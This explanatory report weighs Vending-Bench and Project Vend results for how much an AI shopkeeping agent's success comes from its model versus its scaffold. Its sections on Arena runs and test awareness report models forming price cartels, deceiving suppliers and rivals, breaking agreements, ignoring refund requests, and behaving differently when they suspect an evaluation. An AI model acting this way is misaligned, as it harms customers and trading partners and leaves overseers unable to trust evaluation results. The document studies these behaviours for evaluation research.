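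## Keeping the simulated shop the same and changing the model

When GPT-5.5 took over the Stockholm café, it inherited what Gemini had bought and a much smaller bank balance. A simulation avoids this problem because every model can start with the same money and an empty machine. Andon Labs described such a simulation in *Vending-Bench*, dated February 2025, shortly before Claudius began trading.

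### How the simulated shop works

The agent begins with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers with a search tool and emails them to ask what they sell. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the replies using real information about each wholesaler. To place an order, the agent emails the products and quantities it wants, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storeroom a few days later. A second agent stands in for a human helper and stocks the machine, changes prices and collects the cash on request.

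The simulation calculates sales with a formula instead of using real customers. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how much sales change with price. Suppose a drink costs the shop $1, has a reference price of $2 and normally sells 10 a day. Sales fall by 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent the shop charges above the reference price. At $2, daily profit is $10. At $2.20, sales drop to 8.5 but profit rises to $10.20. At $2.40, sales drop to 7 and profit falls to $9.80. The simulation then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

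Andon Labs kept the scaffold to a loop, the business tools and three places to store notes, partly because a more complex one might favour certain models. In the first version, the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and a run stops after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Andon Labs runs each model five times and averages its final net worth, which is its cash, any money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

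Replacing the model within one version of the simulation holds the scaffold fixed, which corresponds to moving down a single column of the table of four possible shops. The simulation has no laser etcher, new London office or staff who get bored of asking for discounts, so these can't affect the comparison. The result is the model's effect with that scaffold, and in a case like world C, the effect could be very different with another one. The simulated shop isn't perfectly constant, because the wholesalers' details come from the live internet, and two models tested a year apart may deal with somewhat different suppliers.

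### Scores on each version

Andon Labs later replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. The table gives average scores from both tests. Scores within a column are comparable, but scores across a row are not, because the second version changed the shop and the scoring as well as the tools.

| Model | Version 1, net worth | Version 2, money balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | – |
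| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2,465 | $3,839 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $4,388 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | $15,515 |

GPT-6 Astra led the second version in September 2026. Its balance was about four times that of Sonnet 4.5, the last model Anthropic names in its account of phase two. So the choice of model can matter a great deal when the prompt and tools are at least roughly the same.

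For Project Vend, scores for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 would be the most useful, because those models ran the real shop before Sonnet 4.5. Neither is among the nine models in the original paper or in the second version's top ten. The closest comparison on the first version is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the predecessor of 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5. The newer model earned only $247 more, or 11 per cent. Taken at face value, this is more consistent with worlds A and C, where a new model adds little to a shop with the old scaffold, than with world B, where it adds almost everything.

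But a $247 difference is far too small to rely on. Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs ended with no gain in net worth, and the worst finished with $476. Since all five averaged $2,218, the other three must have averaged at least $3,370. If one of those three had also made no gain, the average would have dropped by nearly $600, more than twice the gap between the models.

The failures often began with a trivial mistake. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed its order had arrived because the expected delivery date had come. The goods weren't there yet, so the helper reported errors when the agent told it to stock the machine. The agent concluded that the business had failed and closed it. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Other models made the same mistake, which they could have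 fixed by waiting a few hours. A tool that announced each arrival more clearly might have prevented many of these collapses, but so would a model that checked again later.

On the second version, Andon Labs publishes a spread next to each average. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181, so the $245 difference is almost no evidence that either model is better. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 ± $1,074, which is a more convincing lead. If the ± figures are standard deviations of the runs, its $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is about four times the standard error of the difference and very unlikely to be due to chance. If they are already standard errors, the lead is less than twice the standard error of the difference, and chance is a more plausible explanation.

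Opus 5's $11,182 comes from the single-player test, since it appears on Andon Labs' leaderboard for models playing alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both place the figure in a contest between three models. The two reports also contradict each other about the result of that contest. Vending Times writes that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, while TechRepublic writes that GPT-5.6 Sol won.

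Newer models don't always do better. In September 2026 Andon Labs ran three new models six times each (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235, which was $1,947 less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Fable 5.1, another recent Claude model, made $5,422. The fact that a model was newer is therefore not enough to show that switching to it helped the shop in Project Vend.

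Even the best scores are low compared with what the simulated shop could earn. In the first version, one person played for five hours without preparation and finished with $844, more than most models did. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year in the second version. GPT-6 Astra reached about a quarter of that.

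### Why the two versions don't measure the effect of a scaffold

The second version gave agents better tools for notes and reminders, but Andon Labs changed many other things at the same time. Better scaffolding may therefore not be the only reason a model scored differently on the two versions.

| Change in version 2 | What it altered |
|---|---|
| Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods | The shop |
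| Deliveries run late and suppliers go out of business | The shop |
| Customers write in to demand refunds | The shop |
| Runs last a full year, usually 3,000 to 6,000 messages | The measurement |
| Only money in the bank counts | The measurement |
| The prompt states more clearly what counts as success | The scaffold |
| The model sees up to about 69,000 tokens of history | The scaffold |
| Better tools for notes and reminders | The scaffold |

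Among the several models with scores on both versions, Sonnet 4.5 gained $1,374 and Gemini 3 Pro $1,090, but GPT-5.1 lost $906. If better notes and reminders were the main cause, all three would probably have gained, unless GPT-5.1 used the tools very badly.

The new suppliers are a more likely reason for the difference in sign. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Andon Labs found that GPT-5.1 trusted its surroundings too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also paid $2.40 per can of soda and $6 per energy drink. Such trust would have cost less in the first version, where suppliers didn't set out to cheat. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro presumably handled the dishonest suppliers better and could benefit from the longer, year-long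 run.

Running the simulation for a full year should raise the score of any model that makes steady sales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs on the first version lasted roughly 124 simulated days on average, about a third of a year. A model with runs of that length would roughly triple its profit over 365 days if it kept earning at the same rate. Sonnet 4.5's score rose by only 56 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's by 25 per cent, so something in the new version may have made each day less profitable for them. We can't be sure without knowing how many days their earlier runs lasted.

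Scoring could matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run on the first version built up a large stock, which counted towards its net worth. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, the two best models in the paper, ended with more cash than the $500 it started with. Under the second version's rule, the other nine would have counted as losses, even though the agents had made the same decisions.

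So many things changed at once that the three differences are consistent with almost any effect of the new scaffold. If the scaffold added $800 to every model's result, the other changes added $574 for Sonnet 4.5 and subtracted $1,706 for GPT-5.1. If it instead subtracted $800 from every result, the other changes added $2,174 for Sonnet 4.5 and subtracted $106 for GPT-5.1. Averaging the three differences wouldn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because the other changes affected all three models too.

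The gap between two models depends on the shop. Sonnet 4.5 gained $2,280 on GPT-5.1 from the first version to the second, while Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly similar, going from $1,923 to $1,639. A model's advantage in a shop with honest suppliers may therefore be a poor guide to its advantage in one with dishonest suppliers, or in an office of journalists.

### Whether the scaffold stayed fixed within version 2

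Comparisons within the second version isolate the model's effect better, but its scaffold may have changed too. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of an early form of the test, describes automatic trimming, which deletes old messages once the history reaches 69,000 tokens. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (28 May 2026) instead describes compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary. That summary may keep details that trimming would delete, such as a supplier's price or an unpaid bill.

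Andon Labs doesn't give a date for the change and seems not to have retested every older model. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from February, gives Opus 4.6 an average of $8,017.59, and the leaderboard still showed that figure in September. If compaction arrived between February and May, the rise of $3,164 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 reflects both a new model and a new way of handling memory. The change could matter, since Andon Labs suspects frequent compaction contributed to a poor result for Opus 4.8.

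Comparing models that Andon Labs tested together is safer. The best and worst of the three models in its September post were $5,193 apart, and all three presumably ran with the same memory system. Large score gaps between models can therefore arise without any difference in how history is handled.

### From refusing cartels to forming them

The model also affects how an agent treats other people and agents, most clearly in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive form of Vending-Bench 2 where several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers almost always choose the cheapest product, so a price war can wipe out everyone's margins, and agents can gain by agreeing to keep prices high.

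Arena balances are less useful than single-player balances for measuring a model's ability, because they also depend on the model's rivals. When each played alone, Grok 4.7 earned $1,302 more than Opus 5.5. In four games against each other and GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094, which was $164 more than Grok 4.7. With so few games, the reversal could also be luck.

The early Claude models in these tests, like Claudius, were reluctant to put profit first. Sonnet 4.5 refused to fix prices, explaining that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion."

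Opus 4.6 behaved very differently. Futurism reports that it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and congratulated itself when the plan worked. It sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. When rivals ran short, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup. Claude World adds that it falsely claimed to be loyal to a supplier and made up competing quotes. According to Andon Labs, two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also used deceptive and power-seeking business practices.

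The trend did not continue steadily. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found no deception in its runs. When it refused to collude, it generally seemed to be avoiding a possible penalty in the simulation, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had objected on principle. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later model Fable 5 started every price agreement in five Arena runs. In one run, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

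Five runs is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran more business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to make a deal. But Andon Labs found that the share of Fable 5's emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

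Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and violated 11 of the resulting agreements, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it once abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

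Opus 5.5, the next model, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still deceived suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the false one. This was clearly a lie by that standard, not a memory failure.

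Some successful models behaved better. Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score, never lied. GPT-5.6 Sol paid far more in refunds than Opus 5 and still won their contest. So a model can be honest and still score highly. But GPT-6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not been charged for.

### What this suggests about training

The prompt for the second version tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. This instruction doesn't seem enough to explain the cartels, because models behaved differently in shops that were all built to reward profit. Sonnet 4.5 declined to join a cartel, Opus 5 took part in one in every game and Opus 5.5 refused. The prompt probably encourages ruthless behaviour in models already inclined towards it.

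That inclination most likely comes from training, because training is what makes one model different from another. Andon Labs holds that models learn bad behaviour when their training environments reward it, and then rationalise it, but the firm did not test this by retraining a model with different rewards. Greater ability could also contribute, since a model has to notice that a cartel would be profitable before it can form one. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5.5 both recognised the opportunity and turned it down.

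Changing only the model can turn an agent that refuses easy profits into one that ignores refund requests, which supports Anthropic's suspicion that Claudius gave things away partly because of how it was trained. But an agent might cheat a simulated supplier by email and still give in to a friendly colleague on Slack. The simulation also seems to penalize ignoring complaints very little. Customers of a real office shop would probably stop buying from one that ignored them, so some of the behavior that earns a high score in the simulation could damage a real business.

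### Agents that recognise the test

Several models have noted that the shop is not real. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. If a model cheats because it thinks nobody will be hurt, the test overstates how badly it would treat real people. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson doubts that believing the shop is simulated makes the behaviour safe, because people can tell a video game from reality but nobody has established that models can reliably do the same.

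The opposite error is also possible, since a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because it thought the simulation might punish it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment outside Vending-Bench, in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at one task. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt included a sentence mentioning that the task measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence only lowered the rate from 57 to 53 per cent.

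Anthropic's audits suggest that such awareness is becoming more common. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a real choice in 32 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, we can't correct the Vending-Bench results for test awareness.

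It can also affect how much money a model makes. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the benchmark, including that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. Fable 5.2 still finished twelfth, although knowing how the simulation calculates demand should in principle have helped. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices.

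If suspicion caused this caution, Fable 5.2 might do better in a real shop than its rank suggests. More runs of the same simulation would not test this, because the suspicion would be present in every run. They would reduce the uncertainty due to luck, but one simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs about $810 in model fees, so twenty runs would cost around $16,200.

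## Keeping the model the same and changing the scaffold

Anthropic has published no results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 running the shop with the phase-two scaffold, the combination on which the diagnosis depends. The closest evidence comes from tests that keep the model the same and change its scaffold. These tests use other models, mostly on tasks very different from shopkeeping, but they can still show how large a scaffold's effect can be and whether it is similar for every model.

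### Memory in the original Vending-Bench

Andon Labs ran one such test for the original *Vending-Bench* paper. It let GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, see the last 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of its history, and ran each version five times. The agents with longer memories did worse. Andon Labs saw this as part of a general pattern in which models perform worse when they have more text to look through.

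The evidence is limited even for this one model. With 30,000 tokens, two of the five runs ended with a gain in net worth, and the other three failed early without selling much. One more lucky or unlucky run could have changed the average a lot. GPT-4o mini is also a weak model by the standards of 2026, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

Andon Labs did not add or remove any tools. It recorded how often the agents used their note-taking tools and found no significant difference across the three memory sizes, although an agent that has a smaller memory has more need for notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day but never read one back. Another memory tool would probably have done little for an agent that did not reread the notes it already had.

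In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of using the required format, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. The scaffold only prompted it to continue its mission by using its tools. Either an error message explaining the format or a better model might have ended the problem at once.

The firm also varied the business's starting cash and daily fee. GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items when it started with $100 instead of $500, and every run ended before day 100 when the daily fee was $5 instead of $2. Removing the fee made the business easier to run but did not increase sales, because the agent got stuck waiting for the next day.

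### Did the agents fail because their memory filled up?

The paper also tested whether long inputs alone could explain the breakdowns. If they could, performance should fall while the input grows and stop falling once the input reaches its limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached its 30,000-token limit after 51 days on average but kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, over three weeks before it reached its limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the day a model reached its limit and the day it stopped selling was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

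That low figure depends almost entirely on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Even that correlation wouldn't prove that a full memory causes breakdowns. A model that uses few tokens per simulated day will get through more days before its memory fills, and also before it makes a given number of mistakes.

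Once the context window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so an agent can lose track of an order weeks after the window fills. The dates are therefore evidence against the idea that long inputs alone confuse the models, but only weak evidence on whether the models fail because they have forgotten something. Andon Labs went too far when it suggested in the paper's summary that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. For the same reason, the finding doesn't refute the later suggestion that a full context window contributed to the collapse in the newsroom.

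### Claude Opus 4.8 and the cost of longer reasoning

In May 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the second version of the simulation and was surprised by how badly it did. The model earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and lost to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the competitive version.

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. In the competitive version, it charged far more than its rivals for Coke and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped. Its reasoning mentioned "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE.

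Opus 4.8 has an effort setting that influences how much text it writes to itself before it acts. Andon Labs had used the "Max" setting, so it repeated the test on "High". The same model did much better with less reasoning, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

Andon Labs hypothesizes that the long reasoning filled the context window, causing more frequent compaction, and that the model lost useful details each time. On Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as on High, and the scaffold compacted its history more than twice as often. These figures are consistent with each other. If reasoning made up a quarter of the text in the window on High and nothing else changed, five times as much reasoning would double the total, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.

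Suppose the summary made at each compaction has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a particular fact, such as a warning about a dishonest supplier. The chance that the fact survives ten compactions is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and the chance that it survives twenty is about 36 per cent. The agent could also save the warning in a note, but it may not find that note again among a dozen overlapping ones.

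If the hypothesis is right, the model did poorly because it wrote a great deal and the scaffold had limited room for it. With a larger window, or with software that removed old reasoning sooner, the same long reasoning might have been harmless or even useful. Opus 4.7 wrote about a fifth as much on Max, so the same scaffold suited it better. The gap between the two models on this test would then partly reflect how well each one fits Andon Labs' way of handling memory.

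Reasoning effort is hard to classify. Operators choose it, as they choose a prompt, without changing the trained model, so in that sense it belongs to the scaffold. But it works only because the model was trained to respond to it, and two models can respond very differently to the same setting, as Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did on Max. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article about the model's release, Opus 4.8 also decides at each turn whether to reason at all. It is safest to treat effort as a third factor and report it with every result.

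The comparison can't confirm the hypothesis, because lowering the effort reduced both the reasoning and the compactions. Long reasoning might have lowered the score directly, for example by leading the model to rewrite its strategy again. One could test the hypothesis by running Opus 4.8 on Max with a context window large enough that compaction happened no more often than on High. If the score recovered, compaction probably caused the drop.

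Anthropic had a different explanation, which concerns only the model. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's official report, quotes it. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it contributed to dishonesty. The company says the omission made the new model easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A general decline in ability is unlikely, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability tests.

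Each explanation may account for a different part of the result. Opus 4.8 lacked the training at both settings, so that can't explain why it did better on High than on Max. Compaction can't easily explain why Opus 4.8 on High still did worse than Opus 4.7 on Max, because the two used similar amounts of reasoning. The duplicate notes look like a memory problem and the payments to scammers look like a result of the missing training, though an agent that forgets a warning can also pay the same scammer twice.

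### A puzzle test with two scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a much cleaner comparison from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, scores agents partly on how many actions they need compared with people.

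ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model has to decide what to write in the notes it carries through the game. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The best score rose from 62.7 per cent with the Standard scaffold to 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

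Those two scores come from different effort settings. The table compares the scaffolds at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The same model scored between 36 and 81 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard scaffold, depending on how much it reasoned. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard scaffold but hardly affected them with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100 per cent have little room to rise. The Provider Adapter also cost less on Max, at $17,332 compared with $26,098.

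More reasoning mostly helped GPT-6 Astra in the Standard scaffold but hurt Opus 4.8 in the simulated shop. The effect of compaction also varies. Compaction is better than losing old messages altogether, but an agent that has to compact its history very often may still lose more than one that rarely needs to.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published only the joint effect of the two settings, so we don't know which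 helped more.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than a low score suggests, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. The gain probably also depends on training. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the official scaffold removed something GPT-5.6 Sol was trained to rely on.

These results roughly fill the missing cell, though for a different task. The older model scored 38.3 per cent with the better scaffold. The newer one scored 62.7 per cent without it and 98.6 per cent with it, both at maximum effort. The comparison is rough because GPT-6 Astra played a separate set of games. If it holds, the better scaffold nearly tripled the older model's score but still left it well behind the newer one. In Project Vend, a similar result would support the improvement claim but not the sufficiency claim.

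NVIDIA claims an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30 per cent on its own to 100 per cent inside NVIDIA's AVO agent system. The company was promoting its own system. The difference also measures the scaffold's effect only if both scores come from the same games.

### Studies that combine several models with several scaffolds

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) points out that researchers rarely measure directly how much of an agent's success comes from its scaffold. Some recent studies do measure this, by running the same set of models in several scaffolds.

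*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, reports that a single model's score on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard changed by up to nearly 48 percentage points between scaffolds. This is one of the largest reported effects and the most extreme of many comparisons, so it doesn't show how much scaffolds usually matter. On a well-known set of programming problems, an independent group found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

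In the Exgentic study, reported in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Bandel and colleagues ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. Among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of design, although the design still made a difference for any given model.

Two other studies give results for all four combinations of an older or newer model with a weaker or stronger scaffold. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, ran the same two Claude models that Andon Labs compared in four scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) is closer to a shop, with 15 retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. In its weaker scaffold, ReAct, the model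 writes out its reasoning and next action as text, while the stronger one uses the model's built-in format for calling tools.

| | PolyWorkBench (Opus 4.7 and 4.8) | τ-bench retail (GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, weaker scaffold | 61.2% | 6 of 15 |
| Older model, stronger scaffold | 79.7% | 10 of 15 |
| Newer model, weaker scaffold | 69.8% | 8 of 15 |
| Newer model, stronger scaffold | 92.3% | 11 of 15 |

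In both tests, the older model with the stronger scaffold beat the newer model with the weaker one. On PolyWorkBench, the stronger scaffold added 18.5 points to Opus 4.7 and 22.5 to Opus 4.8, so the interaction between model and scaffold was only 4 points. If Project Vend had followed this pattern, the new scaffold would have produced well over half the improvement, and Sonnet 3.7 would have gained a great deal from it.

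But the table makes the scaffold look more important than it would in a typical comparison. It uses the best and worst of four scaffolds for these models, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 only six weeks apart. Comparing similar models in very different scaffolds will make the scaffold look more important, and the reverse is true of very different models in similar scaffolds. This could be why Exgentic found that the model mattered more. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 were several months and more than one round of training apart, so they may well have differed more than the two Opus models.

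Chance is also a serious problem with so few tasks. When *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* repeated its test of Sonnet 4.6 with the stronger scaffold, without changing anything, the score rose from 11 to 13 out of 15. The largest scaffold effect in the study was four tasks, only twice that difference.

Some models' scores hardly change with the scaffold. On PolyWorkBench, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored between 78.1 and 79.0 per cent with all four scaffolds. More capable models might be less sensitive to the scaffold, because they should need less help. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered that prediction in advance and tested it on questions that require tools, using five models and three scaffolds. The scaffolds were a simple loop, a system that separated planning from execution, and a team of agents that planned, acted and rated the work.

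The prediction was wrong. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, and the team of agents beat the simple loop for Claude models but not for the Google and OpenAI models. We therefore can't assume that Sonnet 3.7, as the weaker model, would have gained more from phase two's tools than Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may have gained more, as in world C, where only the newer model can use the tools well.

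A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while succeeding at different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent, or 32 of 39 tasks, in each of two scaffolds, but in each it completed six tasks that it failed in the other. Some of these differences may be luck, but scaffolds also changed how the model worked. Opus 4.5 examined images at a rate of 62 per cent in one scaffold and 3 per cent in another. An AI shopkeeper could likewise earn the same profit in two scaffolds while making different mistakes, so a test of the diagnosis should record the mistakes as well as the balance.

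Training is probably one reason why scaffolds affect models so differently. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that every model it fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) did worse in at least one scaffold outside its training. The fine-tuned models' scores also varied more between scaffolds than the original models' scores did. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, claims in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model transfers well, and suggests that training in varied environments is the reason. If so, a new model may do better in an unchanged shop partly because its training included scaffolds more like the shop's.

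### Simulated businesses in 2026

We would learn more about shopkeeping from the same kind of experiment in a simulated business. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built a suitable simulation, in which one agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The agent buys stock for a shared warehouse and pays for every visit to refill a machine. But they varied only the model, running five models three times each with the same prompts and tools.

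Shi and colleagues also ran an inventory program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. It finished with about 211,000 yuan. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat it, with an average of about 309,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines completely empty on about a quarter of its site-days.

A scaffold that gave the agent this program as a tool might help the weaker models considerably, if they followed its advice. Shi and colleagues didn't try this. They suggest future experiments with explicit checks of the business's current state and lasting updates to an agent's policies.

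One of their examples shows why the second idea could help. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash placed four requests for four units of a product when only three were left in the warehouse. After the simulation rejected the requests, the agent corrected its mistake by sending the three units to one machine. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests again. It had a notebook that lasted from day to day, so it lacked either a way to make the correction permanent or the habit of using the notebook for that.

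Shi and colleagues also describe two related simulations. MerchantBench covers a single online store, and E-Commerce Bench covers up to four stores that share a warehouse. They say tests of this kind judge a business mainly by its accumulated financial results, which alone can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

### How far this applies to a shop with real customers

The simulated customers in AutoVend choose products using a formula. Shi and colleagues fitted it to sales records from real vending machines, and in a later test period it reproduced total sales to within 0.7 per cent. But they did not validate how the simulated customers respond to prices. These customers also can't ask the agent for favours, whereas people using Andon Labs' real machines do so over Slack. A manager agent or a prompt against discounts is meant to help with these conversations, so a simulation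 without them can't measure its effect.

The τ-bench tasks include conversations, but a language model acting out a customer's request is much easier to deal with than a journalist with forged board papers. ARC-AGI-3 is even less like running a shop. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

The findings on memory probably carry over best, because real agents have lost track of orders and policies in similar ways. They make it more plausible that an old model could run a shop noticeably better if its scaffold preserved the right information, but they don't suggest that it would become less gullible.

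## Designing a round that would answer the question

An operator could test directly whether better scaffolding fixed the shopkeeper by having Sonnet 3.7, the phase-one model, run a shop with the phase-two scaffold. A simulation is the cheapest place to start, and it can run every combination of model and scaffold many times. But it can't fully imitate employees who ask for free goods such as tungsten cubes, so the operator would then test individual changes in the real shops.

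### Four simulated shops

The simulation should use a factorial design, which runs every combination of model (Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5) and scaffold (phase one or phase two). The operator should alternate between the four combinations rather than finish one before starting the next, because the wholesalers' details may change in the meantime.

Both scaffolds have to stay fixed. Anthropic published only an excerpt of the phase-one instructions, so outsiders can't rebuild that scaffold exactly. The phase-two scaffold kept changing, so the operator has to pick one version, such as the one in use on 18 December 2025. The manager agent must run on the same model as Claudius, as it did in the real shop. Otherwise, a shop meant to test the old model, Sonnet 3.7, could have a manager running on the newer Sonnet 4.5.

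The simulated customers must be able to ask for discounts, or the round will barely test the manager and the prompts against discounts. Another language model could play the customers, as long as all four shops use the same one. However, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which describes a simulation of online stores, notes that Vending-Bench results vary from run to run because a model writes the supplier replies. One compromise is to let fixed rules decide when a customer asks and for what, and use the language model only to word the request.

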